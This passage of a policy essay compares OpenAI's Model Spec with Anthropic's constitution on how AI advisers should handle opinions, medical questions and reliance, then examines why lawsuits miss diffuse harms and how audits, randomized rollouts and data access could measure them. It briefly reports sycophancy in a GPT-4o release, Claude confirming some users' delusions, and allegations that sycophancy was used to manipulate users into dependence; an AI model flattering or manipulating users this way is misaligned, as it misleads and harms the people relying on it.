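Neutrality is less safe than it sounds, because any answer has to emphasise something. GPT-4o's accurate summaries of historical events left readers with slightly more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did. Strict neutrality can also mislead readers by giving a weak argument the same space as a strong one.

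An honest view is more useful to someone who has to make a decision, and people can discount a stated opinion more easily than a hidden slant. But if one system gives ten million people the same opinion, they also adopt its mistakes.

Helping people reason seems the most respectful option, but it still influences them. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, chatbots instructed to help people think without recommending anything shifted users' values towards personal goals. Helping people reason can also be the wrong response, as when someone with crushing chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance rather than asked what matters to him.

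OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents on how their models should behave. In the first version of its Model Spec, released in 2024, OpenAI told models not to try to change anyone's mind. In 2025 it replaced that rule with a new aim for its models, which is to seek the truth together with the user. The table compares the Model Spec of December 2025 with Anthropic's constitution of January 2026.

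| Situation | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Contested political question | Describe the main views fairly and say how well the evidence supports them | Give balanced information and do not volunteer an opinion; if asked, the model may decline to share its view |
| User holds a mistaken belief | Stick to the facts and do not flatter | Be tactful but honest, and avoid deliberately vague answers |
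| Medical or legal question | Give useful information, state its limits and suggest a professional where appropriate | Speak frankly about the person's own situation, as a knowledgeable friend would |
| User relies on the model | Support the user's ties with other people | Accept reliance that the user would endorse on reflection |

The two documents agree on most practical points. Both combine the three approaches, calling for plain answers where the evidence is clear and more restraint where people disagree about values. Anthropic's covers scale in more detail. It asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and suggests testing for manipulation by considering whether Claude would be comfortable telling the person how it was influencing them. It also relies more on the model's judgement, which helps in unusual cases but makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether the model has broken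 a rule.

On medical and legal questions, the difference is mainly in emphasis. A frank answer about someone's own case is more useful to a person with no doctor, and it does more harm when it is wrong or when the user has left out a crucial symptom. In Bean and colleagues' trial, many users began with incomplete information, which suggests that a good adviser should ask questions before being frank.

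A model may fail to follow its company's rules. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic found Claude confirming some users' delusions. Publishing the rules still has some value, because outsiders can test a model against them.

### Harms too thin for a lawsuit

An individual who sues over bad advice usually has to show that it more likely than not caused the harm. This is difficult when an adviser slightly raises the rate of something that also happens without it. If statistics are the only evidence, then:

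chance that the adviser caused a given case = extra cases ÷ (extra cases + cases that would have happened anyway)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in every million would have delayed treatment for a serious illness anyway.

| Extra cases per million users | Total cases | Chance that the adviser caused any one of them | Result if everyone sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 17% | Nobody wins, and the company pays for none of the 20 cases it caused |
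| 120 | 220 | 55% | Everyone wins, and the company also pays for 100 cases it did not cause |

In the first row, an adviser with 1.2 billion users would cause 24,000 people to delay treatment but would lose no lawsuits. The chance that the adviser caused any one person's delay exceeds 50% only if it more than doubles the usual rate of delay.

Transcripts help in cases like the one about epilepsy medicine, where they can show exactly what the chatbot recommended and when. They help much less when a chatbot mentions three harmless causes before a dangerous one and the patient decides to wait. Lawsuits therefore work better for dramatic failures than for small shifts in judgement, even if the small shifts do more damage in total.

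Some losses are also too small for anyone to sue over alone. If poor tax advice costs a million people $20 each, they lose $20 million in total, but no one will hire a lawyer to recover $20. A class action can combine such claims if the company treated everyone in much the same way. That may work for claims over the collection of children's data, the subject of a proposed class action against OpenAI in October 2026. It works less well for claims over advice, because each person asked a different question and got a different answer.

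Other effects may not count as injuries. A voter whose opinion moved by a tenth of a standard deviation has no claim, nor does a reader whose society has become less varied.

Governments can sue a company on the public's behalf, usually without showing which particular person it harmed. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states cite dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and harm to critical thinking, and present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

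New Mexico set a precedent in social media when it won a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about safety. But such a claim depends on what the company told people, so a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less and adding disclaimers, without changing the answers its AI adviser gives.

### What audits and data could add

Researchers outside a company can already send a chatbot thousands of test questions and check the replies. This is a good way to find wrong deadlines or sycophantic answers and to see whether a model follows its published rules, but it cannot show what users do with the advice.

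The company is much better placed to find out, because it can release an update to randomly chosen users first and compare them with everyone else. Suppose that 10% of users who describe worrying symptoms delay seeking care, and an update raises this to 10.1%. A trial would need about 1.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. No university could recruit that many, but they would be less than 0.25% of OpenAI's weekly users. Measuring whether people sought care would be harder, and would require follow-up surveys or, with users' consent, medical records.

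A regulator could require the largest companies to run such comparisons before a full release and publish the results, including unwelcome ones. Outside researchers would need to help choose which outcomes to measure, because companies may otherwise measure user satisfaction, which can rise while the quality of the advice falls.

Virginia's technology commission, JCOTS, recommends several less demanding steps. Companies would file risk assessments with the state's mental health department, report serious incidents and submit a yearly account of users' complaints. After a year, the commission would review whether the information was useful. Its staff point to social media, where evidence of harm came out slowly through whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits while companies kept their data to themselves.

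Incident reports are useful for finding new kinds of failure, such as a chatbot that designs medication schedules. They are a poor measure of how common a failure is, because companies that look harder will report more. They also leave out people the chatbot helped and, like OpenAI's figures on users in crisis, don't show how many incidents would have happened without the chatbot.

Companies may have legal reasons not to monitor conversations. Nippon argues that OpenAI knew what Dela Torre was doing because it monitors conversations. If monitoring makes a company liable for whatever it could have seen, its safest course is to monitor as little as possible, but the laws on suicidal thoughts require the opposite. Legislators could reduce this conflict by protecting companies that look for harm and report it, while keeping them liable if they find a danger and do nothing.

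Access to conversations also puts users' privacy at risk, since the logs hold very intimate records. The EU's Digital Services Act sets one precedent for access by letting approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Researchers studying AI advisers might not need to see the conversations. They could write the analysis, have the company run it on its own computers under outside supervision, and receive only the totals. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations worked partly this way, but the company decided what to study and when to publish.
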